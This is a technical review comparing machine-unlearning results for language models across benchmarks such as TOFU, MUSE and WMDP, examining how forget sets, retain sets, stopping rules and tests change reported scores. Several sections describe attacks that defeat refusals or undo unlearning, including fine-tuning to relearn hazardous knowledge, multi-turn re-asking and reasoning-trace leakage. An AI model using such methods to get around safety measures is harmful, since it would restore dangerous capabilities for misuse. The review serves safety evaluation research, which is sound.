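# Comparing machine-unlearning results without shared forget and retain sets

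## What does an unlearning result consist of?

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Training adjusts a large language model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well. No single weight holds a given fact, so a developer cannot look the fact up and delete it. The clean alternative is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted documents, but this costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods aim for a similar result with a short round of further training.

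Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law, which in Europe and California lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. Early research dealt mostly with image classifiers. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers soon applied unlearning to language models, where copyright and dangerous knowledge became further reasons to use it.

A model with dangerous knowledge could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers usually train the model to refuse requests for such help, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is a sturdier defense, because a model that has lost the knowledge can reveal little of it even when an attacker defeats its refusals. Developers can also filter the training data beforehand,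 but *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that hazardous text often arrives with web-scale data over which developers have limited control.

There are two serious doubts about this case. First, Li and colleagues concede that much of the knowledge is dual-use, so removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model. Second, it is unclear whether current methods remove knowledge or only stop the model from showing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field through mid-2026 and found no family of methods whose output matched that of a model retrained without the unwanted data.

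### Training data and measurements

An unlearning experiment involves two sets of training data and two tests. The forget set holds the texts or questions used in training to remove knowledge, and the retain set holds the texts used to keep other knowledge intact. Training on these sets changes the model's weights. Afterwards, without changing the model further, researchers use a forget test to score how much of the targeted knowledge is left and a retention test to score how much other ability is left.

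Papers blur this distinction, partly because they often use one dataset for both purposes. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, splits its forget and retain data into separate training and test portions and notes that earlier work often trains on all of both sets. The split matters because a model can fail on the exact questions used for unlearning and still answer reworded versions of them. Peleg, Singh and colleagues call this under-forgetting in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026).

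An unlearned model is compared with two others. The base model is the model before unlearning. The reference model was not trained on the targeted data and represents the ideal outcome. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the reference model is trained from scratch on all the original data except the forget set, and the unlearned model must be indistinguishable from it.

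### The loss and the main methods

Training works by pushing down a number called the loss. Most unlearning methods push down a sum of two:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, or at least behaves differently on it. L_retain is low when the model still does well on the retain set, or still behaves on it as it did before. The weight α sets how much L_retain counts relative to L_forget. Nothing in the loss protects the model's other abilities when α is zero, while a very large α mostly keeps the model as it was, so it forgets little. By varying α and other settings, a researcher can trace a trade-off curve, which shows the pairs of forgetting and retention that the method can reach. A published result is usually one point on that curve. Values of α cannot be compared between methods, because the methods measure L_forget in different units.

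The methods differ mainly in what they use for L_forget.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the model's prediction error on the forget set, and it has no retain term. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this fails because the loss has no lower bound and the updates from a text don't weaken once the model has forgotten it, so the model keeps drifting until it produces gibberish. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to gradient ascent.

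Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO) as a remedy. It compares the probability p that the model now gives to a forget-set answer with the probability p₀ that the base model gave it. Its forget loss is the average of (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a setting. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient for an answer shrinks as p drops far below p₀. (Papers on NPO call the base model the "reference model", which readers could mistake for the retrained ideal.) SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with p₀ and penalises the average log-probability of the answer's tokens directly. They object that NPO directs optimization effort to answers the base model barely knew and too little to those it had memorised well.

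RMU, which Li and colleagues first published under the name CUT, works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. In CUT, the researchers compare the model's activations under two prompts, one casting it as a novice in a hazardous topic and the other as an expert. Training then pushes activations on forget texts in the novice direction and keeps those on retain texts close to their original values.

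### The benchmarks, and one result

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all generated by GPT-4. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data is the model's only source of information about them. A second copy, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, serves as the reference model. The forgetting score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference model behave alike on questions about the removed authors.

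*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It starts, for each, with a model that had not seen the text. It then checks six properties, including verbatim recall, factual recall and whether an outsider can detect that the model ever trained on the forget set.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge. In the first version of the paper, it has 4,157 expert-written four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions serve as proxies because they cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the truly dangerous material, and the developers removed what their experts judged sensitive. Low accuracy is meant to indicate that a model lacks the dangerous material too. To test retention, researchers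 usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam of four-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects.

The main result in that first version is for Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model. CUT lowered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, from 58.5% to 57.0%. Random guessing on four-choice questions scores 25%, so the model's biology accuracy fell from 40.5 points above chance to 4.3. On a larger model, Yi-34B, biology accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU accuracy from 72.9% to 69.0%.

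The biology forget set for these results was a collection of research papers that the question writers had drawn on. CUT never trained on the WMDP questions themselves, which makes the forget test more demanding than one that reuses its training questions. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also collected retain sets for biology and computing, but found that CUT worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because training on similar texts retaught the model what it was supposed to forget.

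That decision sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, while accuracy on college biology and college computer science held up. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the retain set, because general Wikipedia text doesn't indicate which virology knowledge the method should keep. The MMLU average barely reflects these drops because it covers dozens of subjects.

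### Why hazardous knowledge is harder to standardise

In TOFU and MUSE, the forget target is a list of documents. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of task from open-ended unlearning, where the target is a concept or field with no defined body of text to remove, and classes WMDP as open-ended. WMDP's users start from an off-the-shelf model that learned biology from a vast training corpus, and must decide for themselves which texts represent the hazardous knowledge.

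That decision largely determines what the experiment is about. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a paper on outdated programming knowledge, makes the general point that someone must identify the unwanted knowledge and turn it into forget data before any method can run, and that this step determines what the method is expected to remove. Peleg and colleagues start from the knowledge worth keeping. It is far larger than the knowledge to be removed, and nobody writes it down in full, so in practice the retain set determines what gets forgotten. Wikitext did not settle for CUT whether introductory virology is part of the hazard, and two biosecurity experts could reasonably disagree about it. Li and colleagues chose not to attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

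The missing boundary also explains why hazard removal usually has no reference model. Building one would require agreement on which texts are hazardous, then pretraining a large model without them, which is expensive. Researchers tend to aim for the chance level instead, which is convenient but probably wrong, because a model trained without the targeted texts can still get some answers right. In MUSE, where reference models exist, the one for news scored 33.1 on factual recall of the forget articles, against 63.9 for the base model. Gradient ascent scored 0.0, well below the reference model. A model trained on ordinary biology but not the hazardous texts might likewise score above the 25% chance level on WMDP, but without a reference model nobody can say by how much. It is therefore unclear whether CUT's 29.3% is slightly too high, about right or too low.

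### The choices behind a pair of numbers

Any reported pair, such as 29.3% and 57.0%, depends on at least seven decisions. The benchmark papers already make them differently:

| Choice | How it varies |
|---|---|
| Base model | Li and colleagues take released chat models as they are; Maini and colleagues first teach Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5 the invented authors |
| Forget set | Research papers and GitHub text for WMDP; question-answer pairs for TOFU; news articles or novels for MUSE |
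| Retain set | Wikipedia articles for WMDP; the remaining authors for TOFU; other news articles, or a fan wiki about the novels, for MUSE |
| Tuning budget | Lee and colleagues fix one learning rate for gradient ascent, NPO and their variants; Dorna and colleagues allow every method 27 tuning trials |
| Stopping rule | Five passes over the forget set in TOFU; in MUSE, the first pass after which retention is below the reference model's, or else the tenth |
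| Forget test | Accuracy on four-choice questions for WMDP; a p-value for TOFU; word overlap with the true text or answer for MUSE, plus a privacy measure |
| Retention test | MMLU and a test of conversation for WMDP; nine scores combined into one for TOFU; word overlap on retain-set questions for MUSE |

The table omits the method's name because readers cannot reliably infer from it whether the method includes a retain term. Lee and colleagues list plain NPO, which has no retain term, separately from two versions that have one. On the news data, the retention score started at 55.2 and fell to 0.0 with plain NPO, compared with 40.5 and 45.4 for the versions with a retain term. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, include a retain term in the method they call NPO. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective.

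Even the stopping rule can determine a result. In the MUSE news experiment, the base model scored 55.2 on the retention test and the reference model 55.0, so almost any loss was enough to end the run. But the researchers checked the score only after each full pass through the data, and gradient ascent's score had fallen to zero by the check that stopped it. Checking every few steps might have stopped the run with some ability left. Gradient ascent would still be a poor method, but its published score would be different.

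Differences like these raise two separate questions. One is whether two numbers measure the same thing on the same scale, and the other is whether two experiments rank the methods in the same order. Comparable numbers do not guarantee a stable ranking. Li and colleagues ran two older methods, SCRUB and SSD, on the same Zephyr-7B with the same tests, so the two methods' scores on each subject are comparable, but the ranking depended on the subject. SCRUB forgot more biology, ending at 45.2% against 55.2% for SSD, while SSD forgot more cybersecurity, ending at 34.0% against 38.4% for SCRUB.

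Rankings of methods can also agree when their scores have no common scale. TOFU scores forgetting with a p-value and MUSE scores it with word overlap, and there is no way to convert between the two. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues found that methods with a retain term outperform those without one. In the MUSE news results, adding a retain term to gradient ascent raised the final retention score from 0.0 to 27.3 or 44.8, depending on the term. Someone could use that agreement to choose between methods without comparing the scores, but it isn't enough for a developer to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, because even the best-ranked method may leave too much of the targeted information in the model.

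## Do papers on the same hazard benchmark run the same experiment?

They do not, even when they report the same pair of scores. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 report results on WMDP, and each sets up the experiment differently, partly because the researchers had different questions.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) and *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) both test whether knowledge stays gone when someone fine-tunes the unlearned model to bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues train a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the unlearned one, hoping the copy learns only the wanted abilities. Sondej and Yang remove from each weight update the parts that many texts have in common, so that the update mostly affects the targeted facts.

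Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, studied successive unlearning requests, where a later request can undo an earlier one. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering and can reveal in it what they leave out of the answer. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, used a small language model to generate loss functions, tested 65 of them per run and kept the best. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (the conversation study) examined whether a few turns of ordinary dialogue bring the unlearned knowledge back.

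The table gives the setup of each WMDP experiment. A dash marks a detail missing from the paper's setup section.

| Paper | Base model | Forget set | Retain set | Forget test | Retention test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models (8B and 14B) | Biology articles, plus reasoning that the model writes about them | Wikitext and worked maths problems | Biology questions; share of reasoning texts that leak | MMLU and three reasoning tests | — |
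| Lee, Foote and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Question-answer pairs that Gemini wrote from WMDP's forget texts | Half similar pairs from WMDP's retain texts, half Wikitext | All biology or cybersecurity questions, before and after attacks | 40% of MMLU | 90 steps |
| Sondej and Yang | Llama-3.1-8B | Three sentences for each selected test question, written by GPT-4.1 | Web pages on biology or computing | Selected biology or cybersecurity questions, after an attack | Loss on Wikitext | Wikitext loss up by 0.1%, or by 3% for rival methods |
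| Wu and colleagues | Apparently Llama-2-7B | 2,000 WMDP questions | Language and social science questions from ScienceQA | 800 WMDP questions | The same two ScienceQA subjects | Two passes |
| Batorski and Swoboda | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The WMDP biology questions | — | The same biology questions | MMLU | 300 steps for the winning loss |
| Conversation study | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B | WMDP's biology or cybersecurity material | Wikidata, a database of facts | Biology or cybersecurity questions, asked once and then again | MMLU | — |

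Only one base model appears twice, and no retain set does. The column that matters most is probably the forget set.

### Training on articles or on the test itself

CUT trained only on articles, and the newer papers depart from that design to varying degrees. Wang and colleagues stay close to it. Lee, Foote and colleagues keep the content of the articles but change the format. Sondej and Yang start from the test questions and train on statements of the facts behind them. Wu and colleagues train on some of the questions and test on others. Batorski and Swoboda train and test on the same biology questions.

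When the model trains only on articles, a low score is evidence that forgetting spread from those texts to questions about the same subject. If it trains on the test questions, a low score shows that it no longer picks the right answers to them, but not whether it also lost the underlying knowledge of biology.

This is a serious worry because of how *EvoMU* trains the model. Each training example is a question with its four options, and training lowers the probability of the correct option. That probability can fall because the model loses the underlying knowledge or because it becomes bad at four-choice questions. Wu and colleagues saw something like this on ScienceQA, a collection of school exam questions. A rival method called O3 pushed accuracy on the unwanted subjects below random guessing, and they concluded that it had damaged the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions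 at all.

MMLU also uses four-choice questions, so damage of this kind would lower the retention score as well as the forgetting score. In Batorski and Swoboda's WMDP results, GradDiff leaves the model with 27% on the biology questions and 26% on MMLU. These two scores can't show whether the model has lost nearly all its knowledge or can no longer pick an option sensibly. Their own best loss takes biology accuracy from 73% to 25%, the chance level, while MMLU falls from 65% to 53%. With CUT on Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy ended a little higher, at 29.3%, and MMLU fell by only 1.5 points. These results don't establish that the *EvoMU* loss forgets more and CUT retains more, because CUT had to generalise from articles to questions and the *EvoMU* loss did not.

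Batorski and Swoboda checked for one kind of overfitting. They took a loss that their search had found on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and applied it unchanged to WMDP. It still worked fairly well, with the model scoring 33% on biology and 62% on MMLU. This suggests that the search had not merely found a formula that suits WMDP. The check doesn't address the other problem, because the model still trained on the questions used to score it.

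Sentences derived from the test questions fall somewhere in between. The model never sees the four options, so it can't simply learn to avoid a letter, but the forget set covers little beyond the tested facts. Sondej and Yang compared the weight updates that different sentences produce in a small Llama model. An update to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France affected a different fact with similar wording much more than the same fact in another language. It unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as the original fact, compared with 16% for the original fact in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. Sondej and Yang also note that making a model safe in biology or cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains. A method that cleanly removes a few hundred listed facts has passed a useful test, but a developer would still need to identify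 the other facts to remove.

But there are good reasons not to train on the original articles. Sondej and Yang say that existing biology and cybersecurity forget texts are mostly harmless, so unlearning them also removes a lot of ordinary scientific knowledge. They asked GPT-4.1 for short sentences without unnecessary text and found that this greatly reduced the damage. It wrote 20 sentences per question, but they used only three because adding more made unlearning worse. They suspect the later sentences were of lower quality.

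WMDP's forget texts, its retain texts and Wikitext differ in many ways besides how dangerous they are. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that a model can use those differences to tell the sets apart, which lets it achieve a low training loss without forgetting much that the test measures. They had particular trouble in biology and with methods other than RMU, so they had Gemini rewrite the forget and retain texts as question-answer pairs to make the subject the main remaining difference. If they are right, comparing methods on the original texts gives RMU an advantage that has little to do with how well the methods would do on better data.

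### What the retention score covers

Sondej and Yang chose retain texts close to the hazard, with general biology for the biology experiment and computing for the cybersecurity one. Wu and colleagues say that WMDP has no suitable retain data, although Li and colleagues collected retain texts for it, and use language and social science questions instead. Their retention test covers the same two subjects, so a high score shows that the model kept the subjects it was trained to retain, but it could lose all its knowledge of virology without affecting that score.

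Lee, Foote and colleagues train on Wikitext as part of the retain set, as do Wang and colleagues. Sondej and Yang instead use it to test retention, by measuring how well the model still predicts Wikipedia text. This test can detect very small changes, but nobody can convert a 0.1% rise in Wikitext loss into points on MMLU. Wang and colleagues' smaller model, for example, fell from 53.0% to 46.4% on MMLU, and readers can't tell from the published scores how much better or worse Sondej and Yang's model retained its abilities.

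Even two MMLU scores may not measure the same thing. Lee, Foote and colleagues show the model five solved examples before each question and use 40% of the exam, while Wang and colleagues show it no examples. The smaller sample matters less, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a random 40% of them would give a standard error of less than one percentage point. The solved examples are harder to adjust for, because they help a model with the format as well as the content, and how much they help may change after unlearning.

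MMLU can also miss severe damage. Wang and colleagues tried their method with and without the worked maths problems in the retain set. The 8B model's MMLU score was almost the same either way, 46.4% with the worked problems and 45.6% without. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, the model scored 84.2% with the worked problems in the retain set and 0% without. The models in the table's other papers may not have lost their reasoning ability in this way, but an MMLU score alone can't rule it out.

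### One answer, or several chances to give it

Most WMDP scores come from asking each question once. The conversation study asks a second time, and some of the forgetting disappears.

After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers 24.9% of the biology questions correctly, which looks like complete forgetting, but its score rises to 47.8% when the researchers ask it to reconsider without hinting that it was wrong. After unlearning with RMU, it scores 26.9% at first and 26.8% when asked to reconsider. The first-round scores alone would put NPO slightly ahead.

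The researchers also tried telling the model that its answer was wrong and barring it from giving that answer again. That leaves three options, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time. On the questions each model had missed, the NPO model picked the right option 60.3% of the time and the RMU model 36.8%. The NPO model evidently retained a good deal of the knowledge. The RMU result is harder to interpret, because that model changed its answer only 17.6% of the time when told it was wrong but left free to repeat itself. The researchers suggest that RMU makes a model rigid instead of removing the knowledge more thoroughly, though both explanations could be partly right.

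In the first round, three of the unlearned models score exactly 24.90%, although they come from two different base models. One plausible explanation is that they give the same letter for every question, in which case 24.90% is the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Chance-level accuracy would then indicate that a model's answers no longer depend on the questions, and the model could still contain the knowledge needed to answer many of them.

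Asking the model to answer in its own words can give yet another result. Sondej and Yang tried several losses that act on the model's output probabilities. The best of these stopped the model from producing the harmful answer unaided, but it could still pick that answer out from four options. They consider recognition much less dangerous, which seems right for misuse, since an attacker doesn't usually have four options to choose from. Still, they took the failure as a warning that the method might generalise badly in other ways, and switched to losses that act on internal activations.

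With reasoning models, the forget test also has to cover the reasoning that comes before the answer. Wang and colleagues used another language model, o3-mini, to sort these reasoning texts into four categories, from irrelevant to supporting the correct answer, and counted all but the irrelevant ones as leaks. Ordinary RMU reduced the 8B model's answer accuracy from 61.8% to 30.7%, but 19.7% of its reasoning texts still leaked. Their own method reached almost the same accuracy, 30.9%, with leaks in only 1.0%. The usual WMDP score, which is based on the answers, doesn't show this nearly 20-fold difference.

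The leak score has its own weakness, because it counts repetitive or incoherent text as irrelevant and therefore as a success. The examples that Wang and colleagues print from their method are broken phrases that never form a complete thought. This keeps the hazardous content out, but it also suggests that the model can no longer reason about these questions at all, including their harmless parts.

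### Scores taken after an attack

Lee, Foote and colleagues put most weight on how the unlearned model performs after someone fine-tunes it to recover its knowledge, as do Sondej and Yang. A score of 35% after such an attack may represent better unlearning than 26% before one. Scores from before and after an attack should never be in the same table column, and neither should scores taken after different attacks.

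The attacks in these papers differ a lot. Lee, Foote and colleagues vary the attacker's data, text length and learning rate, then report the most successful attack on each method. This is a demanding test because a method may withstand one attack and fail against another, and they found such cases. Sondej and Yang use one type of attack, in which the attacker trains on 80% of the facts and the researchers test the model on the other 20%. The attacker never supplies the tested facts, so any recovery must come from knowledge still in the model.

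Batorski and Swoboda fine-tune on a fifth of the forget set, which is also the test set, so the attacker trains on a fifth of the questions that the model then has to answer. A rising score might mean that old knowledge has returned, or just that the model has learned some of the answers. Their model resisted the fine-tuning for roughly 800 steps, much longer than the NPO and SimNPO models, before all three reached similar levels. The comparison among the three is fair, but it can't be extended to Sondej and Yang's result.

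Sondej and Yang's test is also small. They kept only questions with short answers and dropped those that the original model answered worse than chance, which left 144 in biology and 203 in cybersecurity. They set aside a fifth of these for developing the method. If the 80/20 split for the attack applies to the remainder, the final biology score is based on about 22 questions. Their question-by-question analysis of the cybersecurity result is consistent with this, as it covers just 28. With 22 questions, the standard error near the chance level is about nine percentage points.

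The paper's headline claim is that its method reduces biology accuracy after an attack 80 times more than the best rival does. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the rival's lasting reduction was at most 1.25 points. On a test this small, a single question is worth more than four points. There is fairly good evidence that the rival methods made no lasting difference, but the figure of 80 is close to meaningless.

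Sondej and Yang also found that some of the remaining accuracy may not reflect knowledge. Among the 21 cybersecurity questions on which the attack raised accuracy, the correct option was the longest of the four 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other 7. A model that had forgotten everything could still score above 25% by choosing long answers. These samples are tiny, but the problem would affect every paper that uses the questions.

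### Combined scores

Wu and colleagues do not report forgetting and retention separately for WMDP. They first rescale accuracy on each task so that random guessing counts as 0 and the original model's accuracy counts as 1:

S = (accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

The score is then the rescaled retention result minus the rescaled forgetting result. A model that has not undergone unlearning scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that forgets everything unwanted and keeps everything else scores 1 − 0 = 1.

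Rescaling makes sense because it allows for different starting points. After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B kept 4.3 of its 40.5 points above chance in biology (0.11) and 32.0 of 33.5 on MMLU (0.96), for a combined score of 0.85. Wu and colleagues report 0.87 for RMU when it unlearns biology, chemistry and cybersecurity together. The scores are close, but CUT's covers only biology and uses MMLU to measure retention, while RMU's covers all three subjects and measures retention with school questions on language and social science.

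The subtraction also hides whether a score of 0.85 comes from perfect retention with some hazardous knowledge left or from perfect forgetting with considerable collateral damage, which a developer would want to know. Scores can also exceed 1. In one ScienceQA experiment, a version of the method reached 1.22, which requires the model to score below chance on the unwanted subject or above its original level on the retained ones. A model has to retain some trace of the right answer to avoid it consistently, so below-chance accuracy isn't better forgetting.

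For Wu and colleagues' purpose, the timing of the unlearning requests matters more than any of this. RMU scores 0.89 after unlearning one WMDP subject and, as mentioned above, 0.87 after unlearning all three at once, but only 0.26 after unlearning them in succession. RMU therefore looks excellent or nearly useless on the same benchmark depending on whether the requests arrive together.

Wang and colleagues average answer accuracy with the share of reasoning texts that leak. Their 14B model has an accuracy of 30.7% and a leak share of 0%, which average to 15.4%. A reader used to WMDP scores might mistake that figure for an accuracy well below chance. The average has no natural target, because the ideal accuracy is around 25% and the ideal leak share is 0%.

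### Settings that decide how a method looks

A fixed number of steps is easy to report, but 90 steps on one dataset and 300 on another are not equal effort. Lee, Foote and colleagues partly address this by trying many settings, then choosing three points along each method's trade-off curve and running each with four random seeds. Sondej and Yang stop when retention has suffered by a given amount, which is closer to what a developer cares about, but they had to use two different limits. They allowed their own method a 0.1% rise in Wikitext loss. Under that limit, the best rival method reduced accuracy by only one percentage point, so they allowed the rivals 3%. This was generous to the rivals and makes the forgetting advantage of Sondej and Yang's method more convincing. However, their statement that it disrupts the model "30× less" is just the ratio of the two limits.

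The *EvoMU* results contain a more surprising case. For WMDP, the search settled on a loss that can be written as

1.5·(log p_f − log p₀_f) − (log p_r − log p₀_r)

where p_f and p_r are the probabilities that the model now gives to a forget answer and a retain answer, and p₀_f and p₀_r are those that the base model gave. (The paper averages the logarithms over the words of each answer.) Batorski and Swoboda argue that the comparison with the base model keeps training stable. But the base model does not change during training, so its probabilities are constants, and constants have no effect on the direction in which training moves the weights. What is left is 1.5·log p_f − log p_r. That is GradDiff with a weight of 1.5 on the forget term.

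The loss carried over from TOFU has the same form, with a weight of 1.2. So the three rows of their results below are, as far as the formula goes, one method:

| Row in the *EvoMU* results | Biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, as a rival method | 27% | 26% |
| Loss found on WMDP (weight 1.5) | 25% | 53% |
| Loss found on TOFU (weight 1.2) | 33% | 62% |

The large gap in MMLU between the first row and the others must come from the weight, the length of training or some other detail of the setup, because the formula does not explain it. It looks like a well-tuned GradDiff beat a badly tuned one, which would be a useful finding but not a new kind of loss. A reader who sees "GradDiff" in a WMDP table therefore knows very little about what to expect from it. Even with the same base model, forget set and pair of tests, MMLU scores for methods under that name range from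 26% to 62%.

### The questions changed as well

WMDP has changed since Li and colleagues first released it. In April 2024, they announced in the benchmark's code repository that they had fixed formatting and text-encoding problems and removed some questions, including cybersecurity questions that were long enough to make testing awkward and biology questions with too little potential for misuse. The total fell from 4,157 questions to 3,668, with biology going from 1,520 to 1,273, cybersecurity from 2,225 to 1,987, and chemistry from 412 to 408.

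The first version of the paper, which gives the old total, is still online. A researcher who takes a baseline score from it, such as CUT's 29.3%, and tests a new method on the current download is comparing results from two different sets of questions.

Readers can sometimes work out which version a paper used from its reported accuracy, even if the version isn't stated. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so each version allows only certain percentages. In the conversation study, the untouched Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 66.93% in biology, which is 852 correct answers out of 1,273. No whole number out of 1,520 rounds to that percentage. The starting scores of Wang and colleagues' two models, 61.82% and 75.73%, also fit 1,273 questions and not 1,520. The check needs two decimal places, so it doesn't work for *EvoMU*, which rounds to the nearest percentage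 point.

Papers that use the current download may still not use the full test. Wu and colleagues score 800 questions across three subjects, and Sondej and Yang's selection favours questions that the model could already answer. An untouched model should score higher on that selection than on the whole benchmark, so its accuracy has further to fall. Neither choice is wrong, but scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions.

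### Scores for models that nobody has changed

A model that has not gone through any unlearning makes a good control. If two papers report different scores for it, the difference must come from the test or from how the researchers ran it.

For Zephyr-7B in biology, Li and colleagues first reported 65.5%, and the conversation study reports 62.84%. The removed questions could explain the difference. The scores correspond to about 996 correct answers out of 1,520 and 800 out of 1,273. If the model answered the surviving questions equally well both times, it must have got about 196 of the 247 removed questions right, or 79%. That is believable, since questions with little potential for misuse probably cover more widely known biology. But a change in the prompt's wording could produce a gap of the same size, and the two scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

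The gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is larger. *EvoMU* reports a forgetting score of 0.27 for the untouched model, which means an accuracy of 73%, six points above the conversation study's 66.93%. The removed questions can't explain the whole gap. Even if *EvoMU* had used the older version and the model had answered every removed question correctly, its score would have been 1,099 out of 1,520, or 72.3%, which is still below the reported figure. The likely causes are differences in the prompt, in how the model's answer was read off and in other parts of the code.

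Six points is a large difference in this field, since only two points of biology accuracy separate the winning loss from NPO in the *EvoMU* results. The six-point gap probably narrows as models approach the chance level, because a better prompt can't bring out knowledge that is no longer there. But reporting the drop in accuracy instead of the final score does not remove it. Both papers tested NPO on this base model. It lowered biology accuracy from 73% to 27% in *EvoMU*, a drop of 46 points, and from 66.9% to 24.9% in the conversation study, a drop of 42. NPO therefore produced more forgetting in *EvoMU* when judged by the drop, but more in the conversation study when judged by the final score.

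The same problem arises when someone copies a rival method's results from an earlier paper instead of running the method again. Those results depend on the earlier paper's prompt, version of the questions and starting score, so a new method could appear several points better or worse than its rival before any unlearning has taken place. Reporting the untouched model's score from both setups would at least make the problem visible, and it takes only one extra run of the test.

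## Does changing only the forget or retain data change the result?

Changing only the forget or retain data sometimes changes the result by more than 40 percentage points on WMDP's biology questions, although some changes that look drastic make almost no difference. The evidence comes mostly from experiments that swap one dataset and keep the base model, the method and the tests the same.

### Different texts about the same hazard

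The most direct test on hazardous knowledge comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. They wanted to know whether a language model could write a forget set, so that experts would not have to collect one. They kept Wikitext as the retain set and compared four forget sets for biology:

- the research papers that come with WMDP
- a synthetic "textbook" of 20,000 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from its own outline of the field
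- web texts that GPT-4o-mini picked out of two large public collections
- key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given little more than the name of the field

They tried each set with RMU, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). They searched for good settings separately for every combination and averaged the three best, so a poor score is not just the result of settings that suit a different forget set.

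The table shows the biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning. It started at 71.0%.

| Forget set | RMU | RR | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers | 27.8% | 29.2% | 56.7% |
| Synthetic textbook | 49.2% | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| Selected web texts | 56.7% | 26.8% | 39.6% |
| Key facts | 71.2% | 67.2% | 51.3% |

With RMU, the model loses either nearly everything the test measures or nothing, depending on the forget set. The ranking of the methods also changes: RMU causes the most forgetting of the methods with the WMDP papers and the least with each of the other sets.

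The effect also depends on the base model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, RMU ended at 30.9% with the WMDP papers, 30.9% with the textbook and 31.7% with the web texts. Only the key facts did clearly worse, at 45.7%. RR was more sensitive to the choice of data on that model, and the damage was to retention. MMLU accuracy was 59.4% after training on the WMDP papers but 28.6%, close to guessing, after training on the web texts.

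No forget set was best in every case. The key facts did badly in biology but gave RMU its best cybersecurity result on Mistral, where accuracy fell from 41.5% to 23.0%. CTFTime, an existing cybersecurity set that other researchers had scraped from the web, reduced accuracy to 27.0%. However, it also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 50.2% to 4.5%, while its MMLU score didn't change.

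These four sets differ in topic, length, style and source, so it's hard to say which property matters. Zhu and colleagues suspect that variety helps, and built their textbook in stages to increase it. They also chose the settings using accuracy on the WMDP questions themselves, which probably makes all the results look a little better than they should.

### Turning a request into a forget set

WMDP supplies a forget set, but a real request may name only the thing to remove. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for this problem that covers 4,616 songs from the US Billboard charts and 50 books. Each request names 50 works that the model can partly recite, and someone then has to choose the texts to train on. Lyrics also appear in reviews, forum posts and computer code, so finding official copies isn't enough.

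To measure recitation, the researchers give the model 100 characters of a work and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as recoverable if that probability is at least 0.1%. The forgetting score is the percentage by which unlearning reduces the number of recoverable passages in the works requested for removal. They calculate the same percentage for other works, where a reduction is collateral damage.

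The main experiment applied SimNPO to six models and varied only the method of choosing the forget set. Three of the four forget sets came from searches of large collections of training text, two by keyword and one by exact match. The fourth used the requested works' own text, including the passages in the test.

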